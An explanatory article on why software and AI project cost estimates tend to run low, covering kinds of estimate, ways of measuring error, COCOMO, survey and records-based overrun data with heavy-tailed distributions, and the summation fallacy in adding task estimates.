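# Why software cost estimates run low, and what that does to AI project plans

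## What a cost estimate is and how its error is measured

A software cost estimate is a forecast of how much work, money and time a software project will take. Companies use these estimates to decide whether to start a project, what price to offer a customer, how many people to assign and which delivery date to promise. The estimates tend to be too low. In *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), Magne Jørgensen, who has studied the subject for decades, puts the average overrun at around 30%. Projects that build artificial intelligence systems have the same problem and additional costs, above all for data and computing.

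An overrun figure depends on what people meant by "estimate" and on how they calculated the error. Both vary more than one might expect.

### Estimates, targets, bids, budgets and plans

An estimate is a forecast of what a project will take. In everyday speech, people also use the word for targets, bids, budgets and plans. A target is what somebody wants the project to cost. A bid is the price a supplier offers, which depends on the competition as well as the expected work. A budget is the money a customer or manager sets aside. A plan assigns people to tasks and dates, and usually includes contingency, which is time or money for costs that the estimate does not list.

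Suppose a team estimates that a job will most likely take 1,000 hours. Its manager has a target of 800, the sales department bids a price that covers 900, the plan allows 1,150 and the customer budgets for 1,300. The job takes 1,100 hours, which is 10% over the estimate, 22% over the bid and 38% over the target, but 4% under the plan and 15% under the budget. The team's forecasting skill is the same whichever figure is used for the comparison.

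Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, found that people at one Norwegian software company meant different things by an estimate. For two years they asked whoever was responsible for each estimate to record the "most likely effort". Most people recorded something else, typically the most likely effort plus a buffer for risk, and sometimes the effort that the agreed price would pay for. Where the figure really was the most likely effort, projects overran by 11% on average. Where it included a buffer, projects overran by about 10% once the buffer was subtracted. Measured against the recorded figure, those projects used 8% less effort than estimated, which made the estimates look better than they were.

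In 2003 the same research group surveyed Norwegian software companies and found that government projects exceeded the suppliers' estimates of most likely effort by more than private projects did. Norway's largest morning newspaper mistook these for budget overruns and reported that government IT ran over by 6 billion kroner a year, which members of parliament took as evidence of waste. The survey had not looked at budgets, and since budgets usually include a buffer, the overrun of public money was probably much smaller.

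The actual figure needs the same care as the estimate, because the work can change after the estimate is made. One project in the Norwegian company went from a 50% overrun to 10% once the researchers allowed for functions that the customer had added along the way. Cutting work can also hide an overrun. One of the three researchers had worked on a project whose estimate looked nearly perfect, but it met its deadline and budget only because the team cut back on testing.

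Grimstad and colleagues also checked whether eight popular textbooks and 23 research papers clearly defined "effort estimate". Only one textbook and two papers did. Many older surveys of software overruns therefore probably average different kinds of estimates.

Estimates also differ in how much of a system's life they cover. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal spending, distinguishes a life-cycle estimate, which covers a system from first concept to disposal, from a budget estimate, which typically covers only the next few years. The two differ greatly for IT systems because operation and support usually cost a lot compared with development. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* also describes the rough order of magnitude estimate, which one person may produce in hours from very few details, and warns that it is never good enough for a budget.

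### From effort to cost and duration

Most software estimates start with effort, the working time a project takes, measured in person-hours or person-months. Effort differs from duration because several people work at once. An early version of the University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* gives the example of a project that takes 50 person-months of effort but finishes in 11 calendar months. To get the labour cost, the estimator multiplies effort by the average cost of a person-month.

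That multiplication can go badly wrong. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (Neves, Gama and Garcia, 2026) describes six students who built a programming assistant with heavy use of AI tools. The students logged 35 hours of work. The researchers guessed afterwards that professionals without AI would have needed 329 hours, and first calculated that this would have cost 19.4 times as much as the students' approach. Then they found two pricing mistakes. They had charged for AI use by the token, the unit of text by which providers bill for language models, but the coding tool ran on a flat subscription. They had also valued the professionals' time at wages about 85% above the local rate. Correcting both mistakes lowered the ratio to 9.9. Nearly all of the change came from the wage correction, which reduced the estimated cost of using professionals from $5,678 to $3,005.

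AI tools also complicate the conversion. El-Ramly (2026) points out in *ACEM* that the standard estimating models treat development cost as a matter of human labour. When AI agents write much of the code, an estimator also has to count tokens, the hours people spend checking and correcting the agents' output, and the infrastructure the agents run on. El-Ramly proposes a formula with these three parts but has not yet fitted it to real projects, so for now it is more useful as a checklist than for forecasting.

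### Three ways of estimating

The most common method is expert judgement, in which someone who knows the work estimates a figure for the whole project or for each task. Planning Poker is a popular group version. Each team member independently chooses a card with a figure on it, and everyone reveals their cards at the same time. In a 2024 survey of 93 practitioners by Lee and Senapathi, *Agile Effort Estimation Usage in the Sri Lankan Software Industry*, half named Planning Poker as their technique and another 30% named expert estimation. The survey recruited respondents through an open invitation on LinkedIn, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable, but Jørgensen had also described expert estimation as the dominant method ten years earlier.

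Estimating by analogy starts from the cost of a similar finished project and adjusts for the differences. In an example from GAO's *Cost Estimating Methods*, a jet engine with 12,000 pounds of thrust cost $5.2 million, so one with 16,000 pounds should cost about $6.9 million, provided that cost rises in proportion to thrust. The adjustment is the method's weak point. In 2004 the office in charge of a US military satellite programme estimated its cost at about $6 billion, assuming that the new system would have ten times the capacity of its predecessor at half the cost and weight. Independent analysts looked at the weights of earlier satellites, concluded that nobody could yet build such a system, and estimated $8.7 billion.

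Formulas, which GAO calls parametric methods, relate cost to measurable features across many past projects. For software, the main feature is size. Early on there is no code to measure, so estimators often count function points. They list the system's inputs, outputs, inquiries, internal files and interfaces to other systems, and weight each one by complexity. A system with 20 average inputs (4 points each), 10 average outputs (5 each) and 5 average internal files (10 each) comes to 180 function points. At a typical 53 lines of Java per point, that is roughly 9,500 lines.

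COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model that Barry Boehm published in 1981, turns size into effort. In the version that the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) sets out, the core of the calculation is:

Effort = 2.94 × Size^E × M

Effort is in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. M is the product of multipliers for factors such as required reliability and the programmers' ability, and equals 1 for an average project. The exponent E depends on things like how familiar the product is and how well the team works together. Boehm's group fitted the constants to 161 projects. For an average large project E is 1.15, so 100,000 lines take 2.94 × 100^1.15, or 587 person-months. A companion formula gives the duration, 3.67 × 587^0.328, or just under 30 months, which implies a team of about 20. If the program turns out twice as long, it takes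 2.2 times the effort but only 1.3 times as long to build, because the team also grows.

Such results look more precise than they are, because somebody still has to guess the size and rate the multipliers. The early COCOMO II manual warns that at the outset planners may not know the nature of the product to better than a factor of four. It therefore recommends giving a range, from half to double the calculated effort at the earliest stage and from 0.8 to 1.25 times that effort once the architecture is settled. Jørgensen interprets the evidence as showing that no single method is best in every situation, and that formal models seem on average somewhat less accurate than experts.

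### Most likely, median and mean

An estimate is usually one number, but the work could turn out in many ways. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) observe in *How We Predict Time Usage* that a task expected to take two hours can take six hours longer, but not six hours less. The distribution of possible outcomes is therefore right-skewed, with most outcomes fairly close together at the low end and a long tail of high values.

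The most likely value, the median and the mean of such a distribution are all reasonable choices for a single estimate. Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* gives a hypothetical project whose most likely outcome is 162 hours. The median, which the project has an even chance of exceeding, is 209 hours. The mean, the average over many imagined repetitions, is 236 hours because a few very long runs pull it up. Developers who are asked how long a task will take may well answer with the most likely value. Planners of large projects often use the median, or P50, as an input to the budget, and many statistical models aim at the mean. The mean here is 46% above the most likely value, and a gap of that size has large consequences when planners add tasks together.

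### Matching the measure to the estimate

The overrun ratio is actual cost divided by estimated cost. A ratio of 1.3 means the project cost 30% more than its estimate, and 0.9 means it cost 10% less. The average of these ratios shows bias, the tendency to err in one direction, whereas inaccuracy is the size of the errors in either direction. If one estimate is 10% too high and another 10% too low, the average size of the error is 10% and the bias is zero.

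Many studies divide the error by the actual cost instead of the estimate, which shrinks the largest and most damaging overruns the most. If a project costs ten times its estimate, the overrun is 900% of the estimate but only 90% of the actual cost.

Suppose five similar projects take 60, 60, 80, 100 and 200 hours. The most likely value is 60, the median is 80 and the mean is 100. Three estimators know this pattern but cannot tell in advance which project will take longest. One estimates 60 hours for every project, another estimates 80 and the third estimates 100.

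| Estimate for every project | Average error as a share of the estimate | Average error as a share of the actual | Median overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hours (most likely) | +67% | +27% | 1.33 |
| 80 hours (median) | +25% | +3% | 1.00 |
| 100 hours (mean) | 0% | −22% | 0.80 |

The estimator who always gives 100 hours has errors of −40, −40, −20, 0 and +100 hours. These cancel, so the five projects together take exactly the 500 hours estimated. But when each error is divided by the project's actual hours, the slow project counts for only +50%, while the two quickest count for −67% each. The average error is then −22%, so the estimates look 22% too high even though their total is correct.

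Jørgensen shows that this result does not depend on the particular numbers chosen. When someone estimates the mean perfectly and the evaluator divides the error by the actual effort, the apparent overestimate is roughly the variance of the effort divided by the square of its mean. In 10,000 simulated runs of his hypothetical project, estimates at the mean showed a 28% underrun, estimates at the median a 14% underrun, and estimates at the most likely value a 12% overrun. An estimate of about 185 hours, which is none of the three, showed zero error. An estimator judged by this measure does best by estimating below the mean, and further below it the more uncertain the work is.

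He recommends finding out which kind of estimate people gave and choosing the measure to match. For estimates of the mean, he divides each error by its estimate and averages the results. For estimates of the median, he uses the median error. He knows of no practical measure of bias for estimates of the most likely value, which is a problem if developers usually give that kind. In his example, a developer who judged the most likely value perfectly would still have an average overrun ratio of 1.46. An average overrun is therefore a problem for whoever pays, but it does not by itself prove that anyone judged the work badly.

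### The stages of a machine learning project

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers, so an estimate has to cover work that ordinary software projects may not have. There is no standard list of stages. *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) uses five and *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) uses seven, but they cover much the same work. In problem definition, the team decides what the system should predict or produce. In data work, it finds, cleans and often labels the examples from which the model will learn. In experiments, it trains candidate models and compares them. Integration connects the chosen model to the rest of the product, and evaluation checks whether it does well on new cases. Operation covers running the system, watching for a decline in performance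 and updating the model. CRISP-DM, an older and widely used scheme for data projects, stopped at deployment, and *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020) added a phase for monitoring and maintenance. Teams usually repeat some stages. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes how a team may have to collect more data because it discovers during exploration that the data contains too little information for the task, or finds after building models that none performs well enough.

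## How large software overruns are

Most surveys of software projects support Jørgensen's figure of around 30% for the average overrun. In the largest collection of project records, however, the typical project met its estimate, and a few disastrous projects raised the average overrun to 80%.

### Surveys of software projects

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys from the previous two decades. Between 60 and 80% of projects took more effort or time than planned, and the average overrun was probably 30 to 40%. In a Canadian survey of 89 projects, for example, the mean overrun was 33%, and 58% of the projects ran over by more than 20%. Of 72 projects at American organisations, 61% went over budget and 10% came in under.

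Many overruns were small. In a Dutch survey, 70% of projects exceeded their budget, but only 28% did so by 10% or more. Among the largest projects, those above 200 person-months, 55% exceeded their budget by 10% or more. The American researchers, however, found overruns equally common among small, medium and large projects.

None of the ten surveys used a random sample. Some researchers contacted members of a professional society, others picked large companies, and one team asked its first respondents to suggest others. Reported response rates ranged from 22.5% to 51.4%. Most of the figures come from questionnaires filled in by managers, who may prefer to report smaller overruns than the accounts would show. The surveys' results agree well, but they may share the same biases.

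### The Standish Group's 189%

The Standish Group, an American research company, collected 365 responses for its 1994 *CHAOS* report and published an average cost overrun of 189%, far higher than any other result in the review. Government advisers, researchers and software companies later quoted the figure widely.

Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, tried to find out what Standish's 189% figure for cost overruns meant. Standish wrote in one place that projects overran their estimates by 189%, and in another that they cost 189% of their estimates. A project estimated at $100,000 would cost $289,000 on the first reading and $189,000 on the second. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown of overruns by size, they got an overrun of about 89%, so Standish had probably misdescribed its own result. In a sample of 50 web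 documents, half gave the figure as a 189% overrun, and the other half as 189% of the estimate or an 89% overrun.

Even 89% is more than twice what the other surveys found. Standish left successful projects out of the average, but these were only 16% of the total, and including them would still give an average overrun of roughly 70%. The choice of projects is a bigger problem, because Standish said it asked IT executives "to share failure stories". Its questionnaire also seems to have had no category for projects that cost less than estimated, so Standish may have counted these as small overruns. Standish would not give Jørgensen and Moløkken details of its sample, calling them business secrets.

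The company's later averages fell from 142% in 1996 to 69% in 1998 and 43% in 2002. It is more likely that the later samples contained fewer failure stories than that the whole industry improved that fast. The 1994 figure of 189% did some harm, because one review cited it as the industry average to play down a project's 146% overrun.

Standish still sorts projects into successful, challenged and failed. In its 2024 report, 50% of projects were challenged and 19% failed, almost the same shares as in 2015 (Arcidiacono, 2026, *Comparative Research on IT Project Failure Rates*). A challenged project may be late, over budget or short of features, so these shares don't show how many projects exceeded their cost estimates.

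### Records of 4,677 projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses project records instead of questionnaires. It covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, at a total cost of $56.5 billion. About half came from US federal agencies through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies that agreed to share their data. For 4,677 of the projects, the researchers had both the actual cost and the estimate in the final business case, the document the organisation relied on when it decided to go ahead.

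The median overrun ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost about what its planners had estimated. The mean was 1.8. The worst case was a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, about 280 times as much. The size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years.

Of the 4,677 projects in the dataset, 1,870 (40%) cost more than estimated, and 495 (11%) cost more than twice the estimate. Those 495 are 26.5% of the projects that overran. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) published these counts in an *Author's clarification* to correct the impression, left by the 2022 paper, that the 26.5% was a share of all projects.

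Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Overspend?* (2012) had already reported a similar pattern in 1,355 public IT projects. These were much larger, with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project met its budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% went over budget by more than 25%, and the typical project in that group cost 2.3 times its budget. Many risk models assume a normal distribution, or bell curve. Under the one Budzier and Flyvbjerg used for comparison, fewer than 1% of projects should have ended up that far from their budgets.

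### How the power law works

A power law is a distribution whose tail shrinks so slowly that extreme values dominate averages. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted one to the projects that had more than doubled their estimates. In their fit, the density of projects falls in proportion to x^−2.3, where x is the overrun ratio. Adding up the density beyond any given ratio gives the share of these projects that exceed it, and the exponent drops by one:

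Share above x = (x / 2)^−1.3, for x greater than 2

With 495 projects in the tail, the formula gives these numbers:

| Overrun ratio exceeded | Share of projects that more than doubled | Expected number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 495 |
| 4 | 41% | 201 |
| 10 | 12% | 61 |
| 20 | 5% | 25 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3 |

A project that has already doubled its estimate has about a 12% chance of exceeding ten times that estimate. Of the projects that exceed a given multiple of their estimate, one in twenty also exceeds ten times that multiple, whether the step is from 2 to 20 or from 20 to 200. If overruns followed a bell curve, that share would shrink with each step, and projects would almost never reach 20 or 100 times their estimates.

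By the same formula, a few projects produce the high average. The 11% of projects that more than double their estimates have a median ratio of 3.4 but a mean of 8.7. They account for about half of the overall mean of 1.8, and the other 89% have an average ratio of about 1.0.

With an exponent of 2.3, the mean is finite but the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is infinite. There are a twentieth as many projects with ratios from 20 to 200 as with ratios from 2 to 20, and their ratios are about ten times as high, so they add half as much to the mean. Each further tenfold range adds half as much as the one before it, so the total approaches a fixed value. The variance uses squared ratios, so each project in a higher range counts about a hundred times as much, and the total grows without limit because each range adds five times as much as the one below it.

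The spread in any sample therefore depends mostly on its few worst projects, and larger samples tend to contain worse ones. Under the fit, a tenfold increase in the number of projects in a portfolio should make its worst overrun ratio about six times as high. Schedule overruns are less extreme. For the 962 projects with data on duration, the fitted exponent was 3.3, high enough for the variance as well as the mean to be finite. The researchers suggest that costs escalate because trouble in one component of a system spreads to others, and they reproduce the heavy tail in costs in a simulation.

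### The lognormal alternative

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the ratios follow a bell curve, also has a long right tail, but the tail thins out faster the further it goes, and the mean and variance are finite. The choice between the two curves matters to a planner mainly for the risk of ruin, because they differ most in the predicted frequency of fiftyfold or hundredfold overruns.

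Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested both curves by calculating how likely a mismatch as large as the observed one would be if the curve were right. For the power law, two tests gave probabilities of 0.18 and 0.27, so the researchers could not reject it. For the lognormal, the probabilities were 0.02 and 0.03, low enough to reject it by the usual standard of 0.05. They also ran Vuong's test, which compares how probable the data are under each curve, and it clearly favoured the power law. On the lognormal curve they fitted to all overruns, fewer than one project in ten million would cost more than 200 times its estimate, but the dataset contains two such projects.

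The exponent is much less certain than the general shape. The value of 2.3 holds for ratios above 2. Fitting every project that ran over at all gives 3.2, and that curve predicts only about 12 projects with ratios above 10, compared with 61 in the table. The real number is higher than both. Fitting only the far end of the tail, starting anywhere from about 7 to 19, gives an exponent below 2, which makes the mean infinite too. Vuong's test compared the curves from a ratio of 1 upwards, so it supports a power law in general more than it supports the exponent of 2.3. A tenfold overrun is clearly far more likely than a bell curve would suggest, but 12% is only a rough estimate.

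### Which projects the records leave out

The researchers approached 367 firms, and 29 took part. Some were consultancies and software suppliers with many customers, so the records cover 872 firms. The researchers accepted data only from firms that formally tracked both estimates and actual costs. Such firms probably manage their projects better than most, so overruns elsewhere are likely worse.

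The data leave out cancelled projects, because organisations seldom track what they finally cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that including them would make the results worse. It would surely add to the money wasted, since these projects delivered nothing. But some of them would lower the average ratio of actual to estimated cost, because a project stopped halfway may have spent less than its estimate.

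Public projects had a mean ratio of 2.1 and a median of 1.0, compared with 1.4 and 0.9 for private ones. Public projects outnumber private ones by 2,759 to 1,748, so a company that applies the overall mean of 1.8 to its own plans is relying largely on government results. Even the private mean depends heavily on a single project, the $1,500 workflow job, which adds 0.16 to it. The tails of the federal and company data did not differ significantly.

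### Why the surveys and the records disagree

Most projects overran in the surveys, but only 40% did in the records. This may be partly because the estimates were of different kinds. Organisations negotiated the figures in their business cases internally and typically included a contingency of up to 15%. In the Dutch survey, a 10% contingency on every budget would have cut the share of projects over budget from 70% to about 28%. Survey respondents may also have compared actual costs with earlier estimates or with bids, which price competition tends to push down.

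Some projects cost less than estimated only because their funding was cut, so coming in under an estimate doesn't mean the estimate was good. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that over four years, half of the public projects in their data had their budgets cut, by 75% on average.

Other official figures look more like the surveys. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the US Department of Defense reported that only 35% of its IT projects were within budget in the 2020 financial year. Whether most software projects overrun therefore depends a good deal on whose projects are counted and which estimate they are compared with, but the average overrun is positive in both the surveys and the records.

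The averages also differ because small samples usually miss the extreme cases. Suppose a survey of 89 projects, like the Canadian one, included a project that cost 100 times its estimate. That project alone would raise the average overrun by about 110 percentage points. Under the fitted power law, a sample of that size has about a 6% chance of containing a project that bad, so most such surveys will report modest averages. The choice of average matters too. For the American survey of 72 projects, Moløkken and Jørgensen give a median overrun of 34%, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues list a mean of 67% and a maximum of 526%. Even large samples can have modest averages. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, reported an average overrun of 27% for 1,471 projects.

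### Figures from 2025 and 2026

*Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), from the same group, has the newest figures from a large sample. Its 5,360 IT projects had a mean ratio of actual to estimated cost of 1.73, and 18% of them overran by more than 50%. For roads, the mean was 1.15 and 10% overran by that much. For nuclear power stations, the mean was 2.20 and 55% did. The IT sample is so close in size to the 2022 paper's that it is probably an updated version of the same data, not an independent check.

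IT is not the worst kind of project by those measures, but its worst projects overrun by more than those of other kinds. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026; first online 2025) compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the fattest tail. Percival's newsletter summary of the results gives an average overrun of 453% for the IT projects that overran by more than 50%. Combined with the mean of 1.73, this implies that the other 82% cost, on average, about 12% less than estimated.

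The two analyses of IT projects disagree about whether the mean is finite. Percival gives the new tail parameter as 0.92. This is comparable to the 1.3 in the formula above, not to the 2022 paper's 2.3, because the 2026 paper describes the share of projects above a given ratio, while the 2.3 describes the density. With 0.92, each tenfold increase in the ratio leaves 12% of projects instead of 5%. The remaining projects have ratios ten times as high, so each step adds more to the mean than the one before, and the mean is infinite.

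Only a curve with no upper limit can have an infinite mean. Real overruns are limited because sponsors run out of money or patience, and any real set of projects has a finite average. The result is better taken as a warning that the average overrun in past records may be well below that of the next batch of projects, which may include a larger overrun than any so far.

### Whether estimates narrow as work proceeds

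Boehm, who developed COCOMO, drew a "cone of uncertainty" to show how estimates are expected to improve as a project goes on. At the wide end, early estimates can be off by a factor of four in either direction, according to an article in Communications of the ACM. This is similar to the range in the early COCOMO II manual. The range is then expected to narrow as the team learns more about the work.

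Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, tested the cone against 106 projects at Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. On average the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst took about 6.7 times as long. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the worst case close to a 700% overrun, but a ratio of 6.7 is a 570% overrun, and the confusion is the same as with the Standish figure. The ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution. The range of uncertainty stayed almost the same throughout the projects, instead of narrowing as the cone would suggest.

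Steve McConnell, who popularised the cone, calls it the "best-case reduction in estimation error" (*Cone of Uncertainty*, 2018). Little's data are compatible with that, since Landmark may have fallen short of the best case. They come from one company and concern duration, not cost, so they can't show how often others fall short. Still, they are evidence against the common plan of approving a project on a rough estimate and waiting for it to become more accurate. A manager who intends to do that should first check whether estimates on the organisation's past projects became more accurate as the work progressed.

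## Why adding up likely values gives too low a total

Most planners split a project into tasks, estimate each task and add up the results. The total can be far too low even if they judge every task well. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes an IT project with 443 tasks, of which the developers overestimated 215 and underestimated 196. By that count they were slightly pessimistic, but the tasks together took 3,130 hours, 15% more than the estimated 2,723.

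The overruns were bigger than the savings. If a task estimated at 30 hours takes ten times as long, it adds 270 hours to the project, while one that takes a tenth of the same estimate saves only 27.

### Why task times are right-skewed

A task can't take less than zero time, and slow work adds more time than fast work saves. Working at half the expected speed adds ten days to a ten-day task, while working at double speed saves only five. A task that runs late also has more time in which something else can delay it. The Sagrada Família in Barcelona was still unfinished when the Spanish Civil War began, and the war delayed it further.

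Many such influences multiplied together produce a roughly lognormal distribution, the curve Little found for schedule overruns at Landmark Graphics. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) reports the same curve for the delays of individual activities. Adding most likely values generally gives too low a total for right-skewed distributions, but the lognormal has the simplest formulas. A power-law tail would make the shortfall larger.

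### Twenty tasks

Two numbers define a lognormal distribution: the median, M, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the duration, σ, which measures how uncertain the task is. The other two values follow from them:

Most likely value = M × e^(−σ²)

Mean = M × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose a project has twenty tasks, done one after another, each with a median duration of 10 days and a σ of 0.8. About two-thirds of such tasks take between 4.5 and 22 days. The most likely duration is 10 × e^(−0.64), or 5.3 days, and the mean is 10 × e^0.32, or 13.8 days.

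| Estimate used | One task | Twenty tasks | Chance that one task takes longer | Chance that the project takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 5.3 days | 105 days | 79% | almost 100% |
| Median | 10 days | 200 days | 50% | about 93% |
| Mean | 13.8 days | 275 days | 34% | about 45% |

The last column assumes that a delay in one task doesn't affect the others.

The mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means, but this rule doesn't hold in general for most likely values or medians. The most likely total here is roughly 255 days. To finish in 105 days, the team would need luck on nearly every task, and one or two tasks that went badly would usually prevent it.

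On average, the project takes 2.6 times the sum of the tasks' most likely values and 1.4 times the sum of their medians. These ratios would be the same for five tasks or five hundred. Breaking the work into smaller pieces doesn't prevent the overrun, because a longer list of tasks makes it more certain. A team that estimated the mean for every task would get the right total, but its estimates would look pessimistic because about two-thirds of the tasks would finish early.

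### The most uncertain task

Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, suggested that developers estimate the median well and that projects run late because the mean is higher. In his example, three tasks each have a median of one week but have σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2. Adding the medians gives three weeks, but the mean total is 10.2 weeks, and the most uncertain task accounts for 7.4 of them. Finding that task is therefore more useful than refining the estimates for the other two.

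Bernhardsson also found a set of real estimates online. The ratio of actual to estimated time had a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.81, which fits his idea well. When he then allowed σ to vary from task to task, he got an infinite mean, but the Student's t-distribution he fitted to the logarithms of the ratios implies an infinite mean whatever the data. He warns that he had only one dataset and that it may not represent software development in general.

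### How much of the overrun addition could explain

Jørgensen, in *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, used two sets of records to measure how large the effect could be. The first covers 42 small and medium-sized projects at Norwegian software companies. The most common ratio of actual to estimated effort was about 1.0, which is what we would expect if the companies had judged the most likely effort correctly, but the mean ratio was 1.42. The second set covers 440 of the small tasks described at the start of this section. The most common ratio was again about 1.0, and the mean was 1.16. If future work varies as much as this past work did, a company that adds up perfectly judged most likely values should expect to overrun by 42% in the first setting and 16% in the second. Adding medians instead would still give a total 21% too low in the first setting.

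This shows that faulty addition could produce overruns of the usual size, but not that it did. The 1.42 is the average overrun of those 42 projects. Optimistic judgement or added requirements may have caused part of it. Jørgensen also points out that the project ratios may be skewed partly because the companies had added up task estimates wrongly.

Still, the spread doesn't have to be large. If task durations are lognormal, a σ of 0.42 is enough for the total to average 30% more than the sum of the most likely values. A task with a median of 10 days would then have an 80% chance of taking between 6 and 17 days, a range few developers would find surprising.

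A much larger dataset supports the premise that people don't usually underestimate single tasks. *The CESAW dataset* (2021) fits a formula to 61,817 software tasks, actual time = 1.5 × estimate^0.85, with both times in minutes. By that formula, the typical task estimated at an hour took 49 minutes, and only tasks estimated at under about 15 minutes typically ran over.

### What companies add up

Jørgensen paid 44 software companies in Europe and Asia to estimate projects and describe how they did it. Thirty-two added up single figures that they either called "most likely" or didn't define. Only two calculated means before adding. Three added a contingency, but a company that doesn't know the gap between its most likely and mean effort can't know how large the contingency should be.

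Individual developers are no clearer about what their estimates mean. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen asked 423 developers what they had meant by the estimates they had just given. Of these, 37% meant the effort required if they met no major problems, 27% meant the most likely effort, and only 5% meant the median. Another 22% didn't know or meant something else. The questionnaire did not include the mean as an answer.

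Most professionals know that software effort has a long right tail. But they may not fully appreciate what follows from it, including how to add estimates, according to *Awareness of the consequences of right-skewed effort and productivity distributions* (Jørgensen, 2023). *When 2 + 2 should be 5* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2022) calls the mistake the "summation fallacy". In its experiments, experienced estimators gave totals that did not fit their own estimates for the individual tasks. The fallacy can also make totals too high. Four of the 44 companies added up all their minimum values and, separately, all their maximum values, which gives too wide a range because the tasks are very unlikely to all go well or all go badly.

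The everyday use of "likely" may make the problem worse. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre found in *What is a “likely” amount* that people call the most likely cost "likely" even when its probability is small. A manager who hears that a task will "likely" take 5.3 days probably wouldn't guess that it has a 79% chance of taking longer.

### Three-point estimates

The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) is a planning method that should solve the problem. For each task the estimator gives a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value, and the method calculates:

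Mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6

Jørgensen's *The world is probabilistic and skewed* gives an example with three activities. Their most likely values are 20, 60 and 50 hours, which add up to 130. The minimums are 15, 50 and 45 hours, and the maximums are 40, 100 and 150. PERT combines the three values for each activity into means of about 23, 65 and 66 hours, which add up to 154.

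The result depends heavily on how extreme the minimum and maximum are. For one of the twenty tasks above, an estimator might give 1.6 and 64 days, with a 1% chance that the task takes less than the minimum and a 1% chance that it takes more than the maximum. The formula then gives 14.5 days, close to the true mean of 13.8. If the estimator gives 3.6 and 28 days, which raises each chance to 10%, the formula gives only 8.8 days. Twenty such tasks add up to 175 days, still 100 too few.

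Actual ranges are much narrower than that. Among five of the companies that gave Jørgensen three-point estimates, the typical range ran from 20% below the most likely value to 20% above it, and four of the five gave symmetric ranges. When the range is symmetric, the formula returns the most likely value. Jørgensen calculates that PERT with the companies' typical ranges would reach 72% of the true mean for the 42 projects and 88% for the small tasks, compared with 70% and 86% for plain addition.

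In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken checked how often such ranges contained the actual effort for 49 activities in three industrial projects. The developers had given a minimum and maximum for each activity, and the actual effort was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside them. It fell inside the range for 33%, 44% and 21% of the activities in the three projects. One of the projects would have needed ranges more than eight times as wide to include 90% of the outcomes.

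Developers may not be thinking about probability at all when they give a range, although the usual explanation is overconfidence. In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen had 62 developers estimate the same small system. He asked half of them for a range they were 98% sure of and the other half for one they were 80% sure of. Past errors suggest that the 98% range should be about 2.5 times as wide as the 80% range. The median width was 44% of the most likely effort for the 98% group and 40% for the 80% group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

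Developers have little chance to learn to set better ranges. Jørgensen and colleagues found that only three of more than 100 projects had records good enough to compare the estimated range for each activity with the actual effort. Giving an honest, wide range can also damage a developer's reputation. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe in *Time Predictions*, 74% of software professionals rated a developer who predicted 900 to 1,100 hours as the most competent of four, and only 9% chose the one who predicted 500 to 1,500.

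PERT also makes the total look too certain. It calculates each task's variance by dividing the squared width of the range by 36, which assumes that the actual value can't fall outside the range. If there is a 10% chance of falling below the minimum and a 10% chance of exceeding the maximum, the divisor should be about 7. In the three-activity example, PERT's divisor gives the project an 85% chance of taking no more than 174 hours. With the corrected divisor, the total for the same 85% chance rises to about 199 hours.

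### Work missing from the list

Even correct mean estimates add up to too low a total if the list of tasks is incomplete. Planners easily forget meetings, rework and integration, and they can't list problems that nobody has foreseen. If the list covers 80% of the work, the project will take 25% more effort than the estimated total, even if every listed task is estimated perfectly.

Few measurements show how a software project's effort is divided among its tasks. Staff at one e-commerce software company in Norway estimated that programming and unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, made up about half of a project's total effort. Anyone who estimated only those tasks would need to roughly double the result to cover the whole project.

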